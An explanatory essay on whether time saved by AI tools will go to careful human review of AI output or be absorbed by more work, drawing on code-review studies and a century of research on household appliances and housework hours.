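# Will time saved by AI go to careful oversight or to more work?

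## What would it mean for AI to free time for oversight?

AI tools save time on many kinds of work, including programming, drafting documents and analysing data. Their output is sometimes wrong, so companies and regulators rely on people to check it. The time saved could go to that checking, or it could go to producing more work and meeting higher standards, which would leave the people who check as pressed for time as before, or more so.

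Software is a clear example. A programmer who wants to change a product submits the proposed code change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and accepts or rejects it. If the reviewer's colleagues all take up AI and each produces several times as much, the reviewer has more to review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 others. One interviewee had realised that reviewing alone could fill eight hours a day. Another kept hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?" The researchers had mostly picked interviewees for their heavy review loads, so these two accounts reflect the high end of the range. In the survey, which went to a random sample of people active in review, the median respondent still reported reviewing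 for 6 to 10 hours a week, or about one working day.

Producing "several times as much" is realistic, at least at some companies. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review has become "a new bottleneck". Anthropic adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. But human reviewers have to read each line whether or not it was worth writing, so the number of lines is still the relevant measure of their workload.

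### Time saved, time freed and time spent on review

Time saved is the reduction in the hours needed to produce one unit of a given task at a given quality. If a report used to take four hours and an equally good one now takes one, the tool saves three hours per report. Time freed is the hours a person gets back for something else after any rise in output or standards. If the writer now has to deliver four reports instead of one, the tool has freed no time. This is called absorption, which means that more output, higher standards or new tasks take up the saved time. People can also spend freed time on other projects or time off, so only the hours they spend checking what an AI system did count as time for oversight.

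People often confuse the time AI saves on a task with the time it frees for other work, and the two can differ enormously. Anthropic reports that its model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years, but Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. The project freed roughly no time, because no one had set aside four years for it, and it created more than 800 changes for a person or an automated system to check.

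A similar caution applies to estimates from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code and judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Across the seven people involved, these estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

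Time saved by AI doesn't necessarily lead to anything an employer would notice. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 and found that recent users of generative AI spent 3.8% less time working. The correlation between the time they saved and the change in their output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers used the saved time mainly for leisure on the job. This is an inference from self-reports, but it shows why hours saved can't be used to measure hours spent on review.

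The condition "at a given quality" is also an important part of the definition of time saved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the original filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the second analyst saved more time. On the ledger view, which covers the work until someone uses it, the second analyst has only shifted twenty-eight minutes of work to whoever eventually finds the mistakes.

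Lijo turns this into two measurements. The first is the share of time saved,

τ = 1 − (average time with the tool ÷ average time without it),

and the second, δ, is the rise in the probability that the finished work contains a defect, as judged by an independent audit. Dividing the minutes saved per task by δ gives a break-even price for a defect. In Lijo's example, a tool cuts 18 minutes from each task but adds three undetected defects to every hundred, so it is worth using only if a defect costs less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. There is an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes to fund oversight out of saved time. Skipping the check makes the saving look bigger, so a company that counts only minutes may find its best results in the teams that check least.

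### What counts as oversight

Oversight here means a person checking what an AI system produced or did, with the power and the information to change or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening, and stresses that a person can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions. The overseer must be able to affect the outcome (causal power), know that a risk is imminent and what would avert it (epistemic access), be capable of carrying out the action (self-control) and want to avert the risk (fitting intentions).

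Time bears most directly on epistemic access, though it isn't on that list. A reviewer who has the authority to reject a change, and wants to reject bad ones, still has to read it to judge whether it is bad. Gaube and colleagues count available time among the organisational factors that make oversight work. This also matters legally, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

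Rubber-stamping is approving work without the examination that the approval is supposed to certify. Someone who approves a change unread has rubber-stamped it, even if the change is perfectly good. A fast approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, since thirty seconds may be enough to check a corrected spelling mistake but far too little for a change to a payment system. Rubber-stamping is hard to spot from outside because careless and careful approvals look the same in the records. Reviewers may also find it hard to notice in themselves. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what practitioners say about reviewing, includes the observation that reviewers see polished code, match it to "looks professional" and approve it faster. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it describes how scrutiny could fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

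Some checking happens before a second person is involved. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, labelled screen recordings of developers working on 74 tasks. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and spent time instead on prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. That review is a form of oversight, and the time it takes is counted as part of the task. A developer who skips it finishes sooner but leaves the checking to a second person, who may not have time for it.

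### Review time per item

How much time a reviewer has for each piece of work follows from simple arithmetic:

review time per item = (number of reviewers × hours each spends reviewing) ÷ number of items reviewed.

Suppose five reviewers each review for 8 hours a week, in the middle of the range that Newman and colleagues' median respondent reported. Together they have 40 hours, so if 80 pull requests arrive in a week, each gets 30 minutes on average. If AI triples the number to 240 and nothing else changes, each gets 10 minutes. If AI also frees ten hours a week for every reviewer, and all five spend all of that time on review, the team has 90 hours and each pull request gets 22.5 minutes, still less than the original 30. Getting back to 30 minutes would take 24 hours of reviewing per person per week.

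The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict what will happen. It is useful because claims about AI and oversight tend to mention only one of its terms. A manager can truthfully report that staff spend more hours on review than ever, even though each item gets less attention. Review hours can also fall without each item getting less attention, if the number of items falls faster.

The equation also leaves out how reviewers divide their time among items and how large the items are. An average of ten minutes could mean ten minutes for every change, or an hour for the dangerous ones and a glance at the rest. The second may well be safer. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 60% of respondents said they had encountered overly large pull requests more often since AI-assisted writing arrived, while 13% said less often. If a change is twice as long but still gets ten minutes, each line gets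 half the attention.

### How researchers measure time

Each of the terms above needs data, and data on how people spend their time come mainly from diaries, recall surveys and software logs.

In a time diary, people record what they did through a day, typically in intervals of five to fifteen minutes. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) traces national diary studies in the United States back to University of Michigan surveys in 1965 and 1976. Since 2003 the Census Bureau has collected diaries for the American Time Use Survey. Respondents go through the previous day in order, and their activities must add up to 24 hours, so they can't report more hours than the day had. One day is weak evidence of a person's usual week, so diaries work best as averages over many people. Broad categories also limit what diaries can show. The American survey puts paid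 work under headings as broad as "work at main or other job", which don't distinguish an hour of writing from an hour of reviewing.

Recall surveys, which ask people how long they usually spend on something, are cheap to run but can be badly inaccurate. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, reports studies in which people's estimates for their weekly activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours, though a week has only 168. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the question. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, compared diaries with recall questions about paid work. In the time-use survey, answers about "usual" weekly hours were 3.7 hours above the diaries. In the main US labour force survey, answers about hours actually worked in one recent week were 0.9 hours below the diaries for the same weeks of the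 month. Frazis and Stewart also found errors in the main table of Robinson and colleagues, who had argued that people overstate their hours on all these questions. One row of that table implied that minus 14% of a sample were men.

Surveys about AI usually ask people to estimate how long their work would have taken without the tool, which is harder than recalling last week's hours because nobody has observed it. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, though they estimated that it had made them faster. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people could still misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from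 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

Software telemetry, the automatic record of what people do in their programs, doesn't rely on people's memory. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes Google's system for this. It gathers events from dozens of tools and groups them into one session of coding or reviewing when they concern the same code change and the gaps between them are no more than ten minutes. The team then asked 25 engineers to keep a diary for a day. The logs and diaries agreed on reviewing time at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, nearly as well as they did on email. They usually disagreed because some tools had no logs, meetings were missing, or engineers did two things at once or forgot to write things down.

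Telemetry errors come mostly from activity that isn't logged. When Google's team began recording when engineers switched to or away from the review tool, measured review time rose by about two hours per engineer per week, though the engineers hadn't changed their habits. That is a quarter of the eight hours in the example above, so a change in logging could easily be mistaken for a change in diligence.

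Developers' perceptions of their work can also differ from what logs record. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of logs from the code editors of 800 developers with a survey of 62 professionals. Among AI users the number of deletions grew by about 102 a month, against fewer than 8 among non-users, yet half of the survey respondents had noticed no change in how often they edited their code. The comparison is loose because the logs and the survey covered different groups of people. The logs also covered only the editor, and an earlier study that the paper cites found that developers interacted with theirs for just 25% of their time. AI agents make time even harder to measure because they work on their own for long stretches. In February METR (2026) judged its own measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

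The most convincing evidence about review would combine logs of reviewing time with a count of the items reviewed and a diary check on a sample of reviewers. Even this evidence would measure how long a change was open on someone's screen, which is an upper limit on how long anyone thought about it.

### Why housework is a useful comparison

AI has been used at work for only a few years, but households have used labor-saving technology, from running water and electric irons to dishwashers, for more than a century, and researchers have repeatedly measured the time spent on housework. Ramey notes that studies from 1912 classify household activities much as those of 2005 do, although only the studies since 1965 use nationally representative samples. Researchers have long disputed whether the technology reduced the hours. That dispute is a reason to examine housework, because it shows that we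 need evidence before concluding that a machine that does the washing shortens the week.

The comparison has limits. Ramey uses the economist Margaret Reid's definition of home production as unpaid activities, carried on "by and for the members" of a household, that paid services or bought goods could replace. Because the work is unpaid, no employer sets the quota or collects the gain. A family decides for itself whether it wants cleaner shirts, whereas a manager may decide how an office worker uses an extra hour.

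The other limit is that housework usually has no separate reviewer. The person who cooks dinner usually eats it, and nobody else has the job of inspecting the meal before it is served. Records of housework can therefore help show whether saved hours become free hours, but evidence on whether those free hours go to a reviewer has to come from workplaces that have one.

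## Did household appliances reduce the hours spent on housework?

American households acquired most of their electricity, running water and appliances between 1900 and 1950. Vanek (1974), in *Time Spent in Housework*, reported that housework hours had not fallen for women without paid jobs, a large group. They spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Only women with paid jobs spent less time on it than their mothers and grandmothers had.

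The figures for the 1920s came from a good source: studies funded by the Purnell Act of 1925, in which more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, kept a diary of everything they did for seven days. Vanek analysed twelve of these studies and compared them with a national survey from 1965. Ramey shows that the studies agree closely. Apart from two small outliers, their averages range from 47 to 56.5 hours a week, with little difference between farm and town or between the 1920s and the early 1950s.

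Vanek also noted that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them. At least five of the original researchers had noted the same. Ramey cites a study of small towns in Mississippi in 1943, in which 80 white homemakers and 80 black homemakers both averaged about 53 hours of housework a week. Most of the black families had no water supply in the house, and only two of the 39 poorest had a kitchen sink.

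The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan built on Vanek's finding and argued that machines had made housework less exhausting but not shorter. In *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in the magazine Invention & Technology, she wrote that the average housewife spent fifty to sixty hours a week on housework in the early studies and still did half a century later. In 2000 the economic historian Joel Mokyr named this the "Cowan Paradox" and proposed that standards of cleanliness and nutrition had risen as the machines arrived.

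Several economists didn't accept that there was anything to explain. One, Glen Cain, objected that the women who kept diaries in the 1920s weren't typical. He suggested that the busiest might have refused to take part, and that those who agreed might have had fewer children or more money than most. If so, the true figure for the 1920s was above 52 hours, and a decline had gone unnoticed.

### Ramey's estimates for the whole century

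Ramey set out to correct for this. The original records of individual women weren't available, but one researcher of the 1920s, Maud Wilson, had published hundreds of tables that broke down housewives' hours by where they lived and how old their children were. From 25 such groups, covering 442 women, Ramey estimated how a housewife's week depended on her circumstances:

hours per week = 44.1 + 1.9 × (number of children) + 16.9 (if the youngest is under one) + 6.9 (if the youngest is between one and five) + 6.1 (if she never attended high school).

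Ramey then put census averages for each decade into this formula. For married women without jobs, it gives 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960.

That fall can't be credited to machines, because appliances aren't in the formula and the result changes only when families or schooling change. The share of housewives with no high school education fell from 95% to 32% over those sixty years, which alone lowers the estimate by almost four hours. Smaller families account for most of the rest. Ramey also tried adding the share of women with electricity and plumbing, and found essentially no relationship with hours, but that result is imprecise and compatible with a saving of three hours a week.

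Surveys that the method didn't use provide better support for it. The formula, built from 1920s data, gives 52.5 hours for 1960, and the first nationally representative survey found 51.8 in 1965. Ramey also did the reverse, using a formula estimated from the 1965 survey to predict the hours of Wilson's housewives. It gave 51.8 hours, and they reported 52.7. So a housewife in 1965 spent about as long on home production as a woman with a similar family and education had forty years earlier. The estimate for 1900 is less certain because there are no diaries from around that date to check it against.

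The pattern changed after 1965. Over the next ten years, weekly housework by married women without jobs fell from 51.8 hours to 43.5. Ramey doubts that differences between the surveys explain the drop, because John Robinson worked on both and tried to keep the categories comparable. Smaller families don't explain it either, because seven of the eight hours remained after Ramey controlled for family and education. Time spent on laundry and clothing care fell by three hours, cooking and washing up by two, shopping and household management by 1.6, and other housework by half an hour. Childcare didn't change. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had, but also mentions birth control pills and the women's movement, and leaves the question open.

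Housewives are only part of the population, so Ramey assembled estimates for everyone else too.

| Hours of home production per week, ages 18 to 64 | 1900 | 1920 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without jobs | 54.9 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Women with jobs | 14.3 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| All women | 46.8 | 44.5 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| All men | 3.9 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
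| All adults in this age range | 24.7 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 23.2 |

Women's hours fell by about 6 between 1900 and 1965 and by almost 12 in the next forty years. Men's rose by 13 over the century. These changes largely cancelled out, so the average for all working-age adults fell by about an hour and a half. The pre-1965 figures for employed women come from a few small studies, and the 1900 figures for men are extrapolated from the 1920s. To test how much this matters, Ramey raised all the doubtful early estimates at once, including doubling employed men's hours, and the 1900 average rose by only 2.6 hours.

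### The source of a much larger decline

Many economists had believed the fall was far bigger. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott argued that housewives' work had dropped by around 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, and others built theories on that figure. Ramey traced it to a dissertation by John Leeds, who surveyed 60 fairly prosperous Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. Lebergott had used a table showing 102 hours of housework a week, which included the work of everybody in the home, even hired help. The housewife's own hours, given on the next page, came to 56.

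His other source was the writer and activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who assumed her numbers for a hypothetical example. Without these two sources, there is little evidence that housework collapsed before the 1960s. Leeds's figure of 56 hours is close to the 56.7 that Ramey's formula gives for 1910, although the housewives he studied estimated their time from memory and had one more child than the average family.

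### Which tasks took less time

A constant total can hide large changes within it. Vanek's 52 and 55 hours covered all unpaid work for the household, including childcare, shopping and paying bills, but most people understand "housework" to mean cooking, cleaning and laundry. As others repeated the finding, it became a claim about housework in this narrower sense, for which it isn't true, as Ramey's breakdown for women without jobs shows.

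| Hours per week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Care of clothing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Care of house and grounds | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Care of children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Compared with the town housewives, who are the closer match for a mostly urban country, women in 1965 spent eight fewer hours a week on food and clothing. They spent six more hours on shopping, management and travel, and over an hour more on looking after people, although the households were almost the same size. Time spent on the house and grounds hardly changed, despite the vacuum cleaner.

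Machines don't account for all of the eight-hour reduction. A family that buys bread and ready-made shirts spends less time baking and sewing, whether or not it owns a mixer or an electric iron. Ramey makes this point about buying food and clothing, and notes that buying things also adds time spent travelling to shops and managing money.

The original diaries survive in the US National Archives. *A short history of time use research; implications for public health* describes them as the earliest time diaries whose individual records researchers can still use. Vanek had relied on published tables, but Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, worked from the originals. The women kept the diaries for a week at a time between 1924 and 1932. Many diaries had names and addresses attached, which made it possible to find more than 93% of the diarists in the 1920 or 1930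 census and learn about their households.

Gershuny and Harms compared these women with diarists in later surveys, up to the 2000s. Time spent on cooking and cleaning fell throughout, but increases in childcare and shopping time offset part of the decline.

To find out why, Gershuny and Harms used Oaxaca decomposition. It divides the difference between two groups into a part that comes from their characteristics, such as how many have jobs or small children, and a part that remains when people with the same characteristics are compared. Most of the change in women's time was in the second part, which they call behavioural and attribute partly to labour-saving technology.

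This doesn't necessarily contradict Ramey, who could explain the whole change up to 1965 by family size and education. The two studies cover different periods and track different things. Gershuny and Harms's comparison includes the steep drop after 1965, and Ramey also found that family and education explained very little of that drop. Ramey's formula predicts total hours, which can stay the same despite a large fall in cooking if shopping grows. The weakest step in the argument is from "behavioural" to "technological", because the unexplained part of a decomposition contains everything the researchers didn't measure, including takeaway food and changing ideas about what a wife should do.

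### Who counts as a housewife

Harms and Gershuny also objected to Vanek's comparison of full-time housewives in the 1920s with those in the 1960s. Many more women had jobs by the 1960s, so the two groups were different sections of the population. If the women who took jobs were mainly those with less to do at home, those who remained housewives would have had unusually heavy workloads.

A small example shows how this can distort an average. Suppose ten women keep house full time, five for 60 hours a week and five for 44, an average of 52. Appliances then cut four hours from each woman's week, and the five with the lighter load take jobs. The five remaining full-time housewives work 56 hours each, so the average for full-time housewives has risen by four hours even though all ten women do less housework than before.

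This could have happened, since the share of women aged 18 to 64 with jobs rose from 24% in 1920 to 41% in 1960. But the census figures that Ramey collected don't show the most obvious form of it. Housewives in 1960 had slightly fewer children than those in 1920 (1.5 against 1.7), and in both years 11% had a baby under one. If selection kept Vanek's average high, it must have acted through something the census figures don't measure, such as larger houses or a greater liking for housekeeping.

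Counting all women, with and without jobs, avoids the problem. On Ramey's figures, their average fell by 3.6 hours between 1920 and 1965. Housewives' hours fell by only two and employed women's hours rose by almost twelve, so the average fell because a smaller share of women were housewives, the group that did the most housework. This is a real reduction in the time women spent on housework, which Vanek couldn't detect by comparing housewives with housewives. It is still small for forty-five years in which washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners became common.

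### Comparing homes with and without appliances

All of these studies infer the effect of appliances by comparing earlier households with later ones, which owned more of them. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004), in *Appliances and their impact*, more directly compared households by the appliances they owned, using a 1997 Australian survey that collected both time diaries and an inventory of each household's appliances. They found that owning domestic technology rarely reduced women's unpaid work and was sometimes associated with more of it.

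Gershuny (2004), in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, replied that Bittman and his colleagues had mistaken differences between households for the effects of appliances. A family in a large house with several children has more washing and cleaning to do, so it is more likely to buy a dryer and a dishwasher. It will appear in a survey as owning more appliances and doing more housework, even if each machine saves it an hour a day. Gershuny acknowledged that Bittman and his colleagues knew of this risk, but thought they had made the mistake anyway. The objection also applies to Vanek's observation that women with and without modern conveniences worked the same hours.

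The bias can also make appliances appear to save more time than they do. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, report that in Peru in 2010 the median woman whose home had a refrigerator and a washing machine did 5.1 hours of chores a day, compared with 6.7 for women without them. Households with both appliances are presumably richer and may buy more prepared food or hire help, so income could explain as much of the 1.6-hour gap as the appliances do.

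Assaad and Ragab (2026), in *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt*, analysed time diaries from 12,979 married women. Those with an automatic washing machine spent 13 minutes a day less on chores than those without, but after controls for income, education, family and neighbourhood, the difference fell to three minutes and was no longer statistically significant. Among women who worked outside the home, it was still about 26 minutes. This might mean that people with little time benefit more from a machine, though the sample of such women was much smaller.

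Other results from Egypt are harder to believe. Dishwasher owners spent 22 minutes a day more on chores, but fewer than 2% of households had a dishwasher. Stove owners spent 38 minutes less, the largest saving of any appliance, yet 23 of those minutes came from cleaning and only seven from cooking. Less soot might explain this, but so might other differences between households, since the one in eighteen without a stove is probably unusual in other ways. Assaad and Ragab looked for a way to isolate the effect of the appliances themselves and say they couldn't find one.

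### Evidence on cause and effect

The best evidence in this dispute that appliances can save time comes from rural China, where the government offered households a rebate on refrigerators, washing machines and other goods. Tewari and Wang (2021), in *Durable Ownership, Time Allocation, and Female Labor Force Participation*, found that eligible households bought more appliances, did significantly less housework and spent more time in paid work. Women accounted for most of the change, especially those with only a primary education. This evidence is better than the rest because the rebate gave families a reason to buy appliances that had nothing to do with how much housework they had. However, the study covers only rural China, and because the rebate applied to several appliances, the results don't show which of them saved time.

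Kerr (2019), in *Household Investment in Durable Appliances and Outcomes for Children*, also studied China and found that children aged 12 to 18 did less housework and were more likely to be in school when their families owned time-saving appliances. Without a rebate to study, Kerr relied mainly on ownership among childless households in the same community to predict which families would own appliances. This method works only if whatever made appliances common in a community did not affect its children in other ways. A prosperous village, for example, might have both more washing machines and better schools.

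The same difficulty has undermined a well-known result for the United States. Between 1960 and 1970 the share of married women in paid work rose from 33% to 43%, and the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11% to 28%, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership*. In *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer used census records to test whether the spread of appliances had caused the rise in employment. A wife might buy a dryer because she has taken a job, so they predicted each wife's ownership from how common the appliance was among single women in her state. Single women's employment hadn't risen over the decade, so their purchases shouldn't reflect a move into work. They estimated that appliances explained about a third of the increase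 in wives' employment.

Munro (2025), in *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply*, applied the method to Brazil and got a similar result for washing machines, but got the same result after replacing them with televisions. Televisions don't reduce housework, so the method was probably picking up some other difference between places, such as how modern or prosperous they were. A further test, based on how many women worked as household servants, suggested that washing machines were associated with less paid work among wives. Munro concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say appliances cause wives to take jobs.

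Even a sound result about jobs would be indirect evidence about housework, because a census records whether a woman has a job, not how long she spends on laundry. *Liberation Technology*, a 2026 study of the sewing machine, found that adoption of the machine raised paid work only among poorer women, while wealthier women who acquired one at home became less likely to have a job. Employment could therefore rise in one group and fall in the other even if the machine saved both the same time on a dress.

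There is little evidence on appliances and housework in poorer countries today. In *Decreasing Domestic Drudgery*, a review for the Center for Global Development, Loureiro and Ajayi (2025) looked for studies that could establish whether an improvement had reduced women's unpaid domestic work. They found 25, of which 13 were from India and none dealt with washing machines, dishwashers or vacuum cleaners. They invited readers to point out studies they had missed. Tewari and Wang's study of the Chinese rebate may be one, though it would add only a little to the evidence.

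The 25 studies do show that basic services can save a lot of time. Better cooking fuel and stoves saved up to 525 minutes a week, electricity up to 567, and easier access to water between 49 and 228. There were exceptions, including one electrification project after which women spent 252 more minutes a week on domestic work. A tap or a gas bottle can almost eliminate the work of carrying water or gathering wood, whereas a washing machine still leaves the sorting, hanging and folding. The large savings from basic services are therefore weak evidence of how much time appliances such as dishwashers save.

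### How much housework fell, and when

The safest conclusion is that American women spent much less time on food and clothing in the 1960s than in the 1920s, and less again by 1975. Appliances probably contributed, but no study has separated their effect from that of the bread, clothes and meals that families began to buy instead of make.

Total hours of housework fell later and by less. Among housewives they barely changed before 1965, although most homes had long had electricity and running water by then. Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, also found a delay, in Britain as well as the United States, and concluded that appliances didn't shorten domestic working hours until television began to compete for the time. If they are right, people cut back only when there was something they preferred to do, even though appliances had already made the chores faster.

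The size of the eventual fall depends on whose hours one counts. Ramey estimates that housework per household fell by 38% between 1900 and 2005, but the average household shrank by 44%, so housework per person rose slightly. From 1965 to 2005, women's home production fell by 11.6 hours a week while men's rose by 5.6 hours, and the average for adults under 65 fell by about three hours.

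## Where did the time that appliances saved go?

Housewives' total working hours barely changed before 1965, so any time appliances saved went to something else. In an article for Invention & Technology, Cowan examined the histories of the washing machine, the vacuum cleaner and the car to find out where it went.

### The washing machine

The average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Electric washers became common over the same period. Just over a quarter of families in Zanesville, Ohio, had one in 1926. By 1941, 52% of American households owned one or could use one in their building.

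People washed far more laundry. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to go in the wash. Housewives began changing both bed sheets each week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s, according to Cowan, the average housewife washed roughly ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had.

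Cowan gives no source for the tenfold figure, and it doesn't cover the same years as the laundry times. If it is roughly right, a pound of washing took about a tenth as long as it had a generation earlier. The washing machine evidently saved a lot of time per pound, but until the mid-1960s people used all of that time to wash more laundry.

In Ramey's figures, town housewives' time on clothing fell from 11.5 hours a week in the 1920s to 6.9 in 1965, while Cowan's laundry times rose slightly. The difference seems to come from sewing and mending, which Ramey's category also includes. Subtracting Cowan's laundry times from Ramey's totals leaves 5.7 hours of other clothing work in the 1920s and 0.7 in the 1960s. This calculation is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that families saved time on clothes mainly by buying them ready-made.

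### The vacuum cleaner

Before vacuum cleaners, people swept their carpets regularly and hauled them outside twice a year to beat them. Early vacuum cleaners were heavy, and one home economist who measured a student's metabolism found that vacuuming a carpet used more energy than sweeping it with a hard broom. Vacuuming did get the carpet cleaner, since much of the dust a broom stirs up settles again a foot or two away.

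Many families then moved from small apartments to houses and bought wall-to-wall carpeting, which they vacuumed every week, or in some homes every day. A family that beat its rugs twice a year, for eight hours each time, would spend 16 hours a year on the job, while one that vacuumed for half an hour a week would spend 26 hours. A much easier job can take more time over a year because people can easily do it often.

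Extra cleaning can mean a higher standard, with the same rooms cleaned more often, or more output, with more rooms cleaned. The vacuum cleaner may have encouraged people to clean more often, but it probably had little to do with how many rooms they cleaned, because families bought larger houses when they could afford them. Some of the extra cleaning would have come with rising incomes even if nobody had invented the vacuum cleaner.

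### The car

Cowan counts the car as a household appliance. She says she interrupted writing the article five times to drive somewhere, including trips for hockey practice, for groceries and to pick up her husband, who was stranded at the station. Earlier housewives made few such trips because the grocer, butcher, baker, iceman and doctor came to the door. As more women learned to drive, businesses stopped delivering, particularly during the Depression, and doctors found that they earned more by staying in their offices.

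Cowan quotes a time-use researcher who wrote in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week "on the road and in stores", compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Ramey's figures for shopping, household management and travel show a similar increase.

Driving was largely a new task, and a housewife couldn't easily refuse it. She could put off cleaning a carpet for another week, but once the grocer stopped delivering, somebody had to fetch the food.

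### Work that moved from paid workers to housewives

In 1960, housewives did some work that families had once paid others to do. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants in the United States fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew, so the number of servants per thousand households fell from 91 to 58. Immigration restrictions then cut the supply further. Many families had also paid a laundress or sent their washing to a steam laundry, which almost every urban neighbourhood had by the 1920s. An electric washer was a one-off expense and the wife's labour was unpaid, so families went back to doing their washing at home.

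When housework moves from paid help to the housewife, her hours rise but society's total doesn't. Imagine a laundress who spends eight hours a week washing a family's clothes by hand. The family buys a machine and lets her go, and the wife does the same wash in five hours. The wife's time diary now shows five extra hours of housework, although the total time spent on the wash has fallen by three hours. Someone who studied only housewives would conclude that the machine had created work.

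Ramey estimates that servants did eight hours of work a week in 1900, averaged over all households, and only one in 1950. Ramey thinks the time saved by appliances may only have made up for this lost help. Some women at the time thought so too, including one quoted in a study of Muncie, Indiana, in the 1920s: "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

However, most women never had a maid. Servants worked about 60 hours a week in 1900, so eight hours per household equals one full-time servant for every seven or eight homes. Even comfortable families spent only about two dollars a month on commercial laundries in 1919. In one large survey from the 1920s and 1930s, 90% of rural households had no hired help, yet farm wives spent about as long on housework as housewives did in 1965. Losing help can explain why hours didn't fall in some middle-class homes, but not why they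 didn't fall on farms.

Moving work into the home can also increase the total time society spends on it. A delivery driver might take groceries to thirty houses in five hours. If a woman from each house instead drove to the shop and back in half an hour, the same groceries would take fifteen hours.

### What raised the standards

Mokyr (2000) argues in *Why was there more Work for Mother?* that women did more housework because they had learned that it could keep their families alive. In the late nineteenth century scientists established that germs cause infectious disease, and most doctors had accepted this by 1890. People came to see illness as something a careful housewife could prevent rather than as fate, and they could blame her if she didn't prevent it.

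Mokyr puts this into a standard economic model, in which a housewife adds hours of housework until one more would be worth no more to her than an hour of leisure. In simplified form, the balance is:

value of better health × health gained from one more hour of housework × (A − ε) + enjoyment of the work itself = value of one more hour of leisure.

A stands for how well the best science of the day explains the effect of housework on health, and ε for how far a household's beliefs lag behind that science. If A − ε is 0, the household sees no connection between cleaning and disease. At 1 it judges the connection correctly, and above 1 it exaggerates the connection. When A − ε rises, the left side becomes larger than the right, and the housewife gives up leisure until what remains is valuable enough to make the two sides equal again.

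The discovery of germs raised A, and decades of persuasion reduced ε. One British ladies' association distributed 1.5 million tracts on sanitation and infant care between 1857 and 1881. Schools taught girls domestic science. Health visitors called on working-class homes so often that, in one anecdote, a woman at her washtub told her visitor, "you are the fifth here this morning."

Soap manufacturers joined in, and in 1927 their American trade association set up a Cleanliness Institute, which supplied schools with storybooks, pamphlets and teachers' guides about the danger of microbes. Mokyr points out that no advertiser gains from housework itself; soap makers encouraged it only because soap doesn't clean without scrubbing. Other companies advertised cake mixes and disposable paper goods, which reduced the work, so the overall effect of advertising on hours of housework is unclear.

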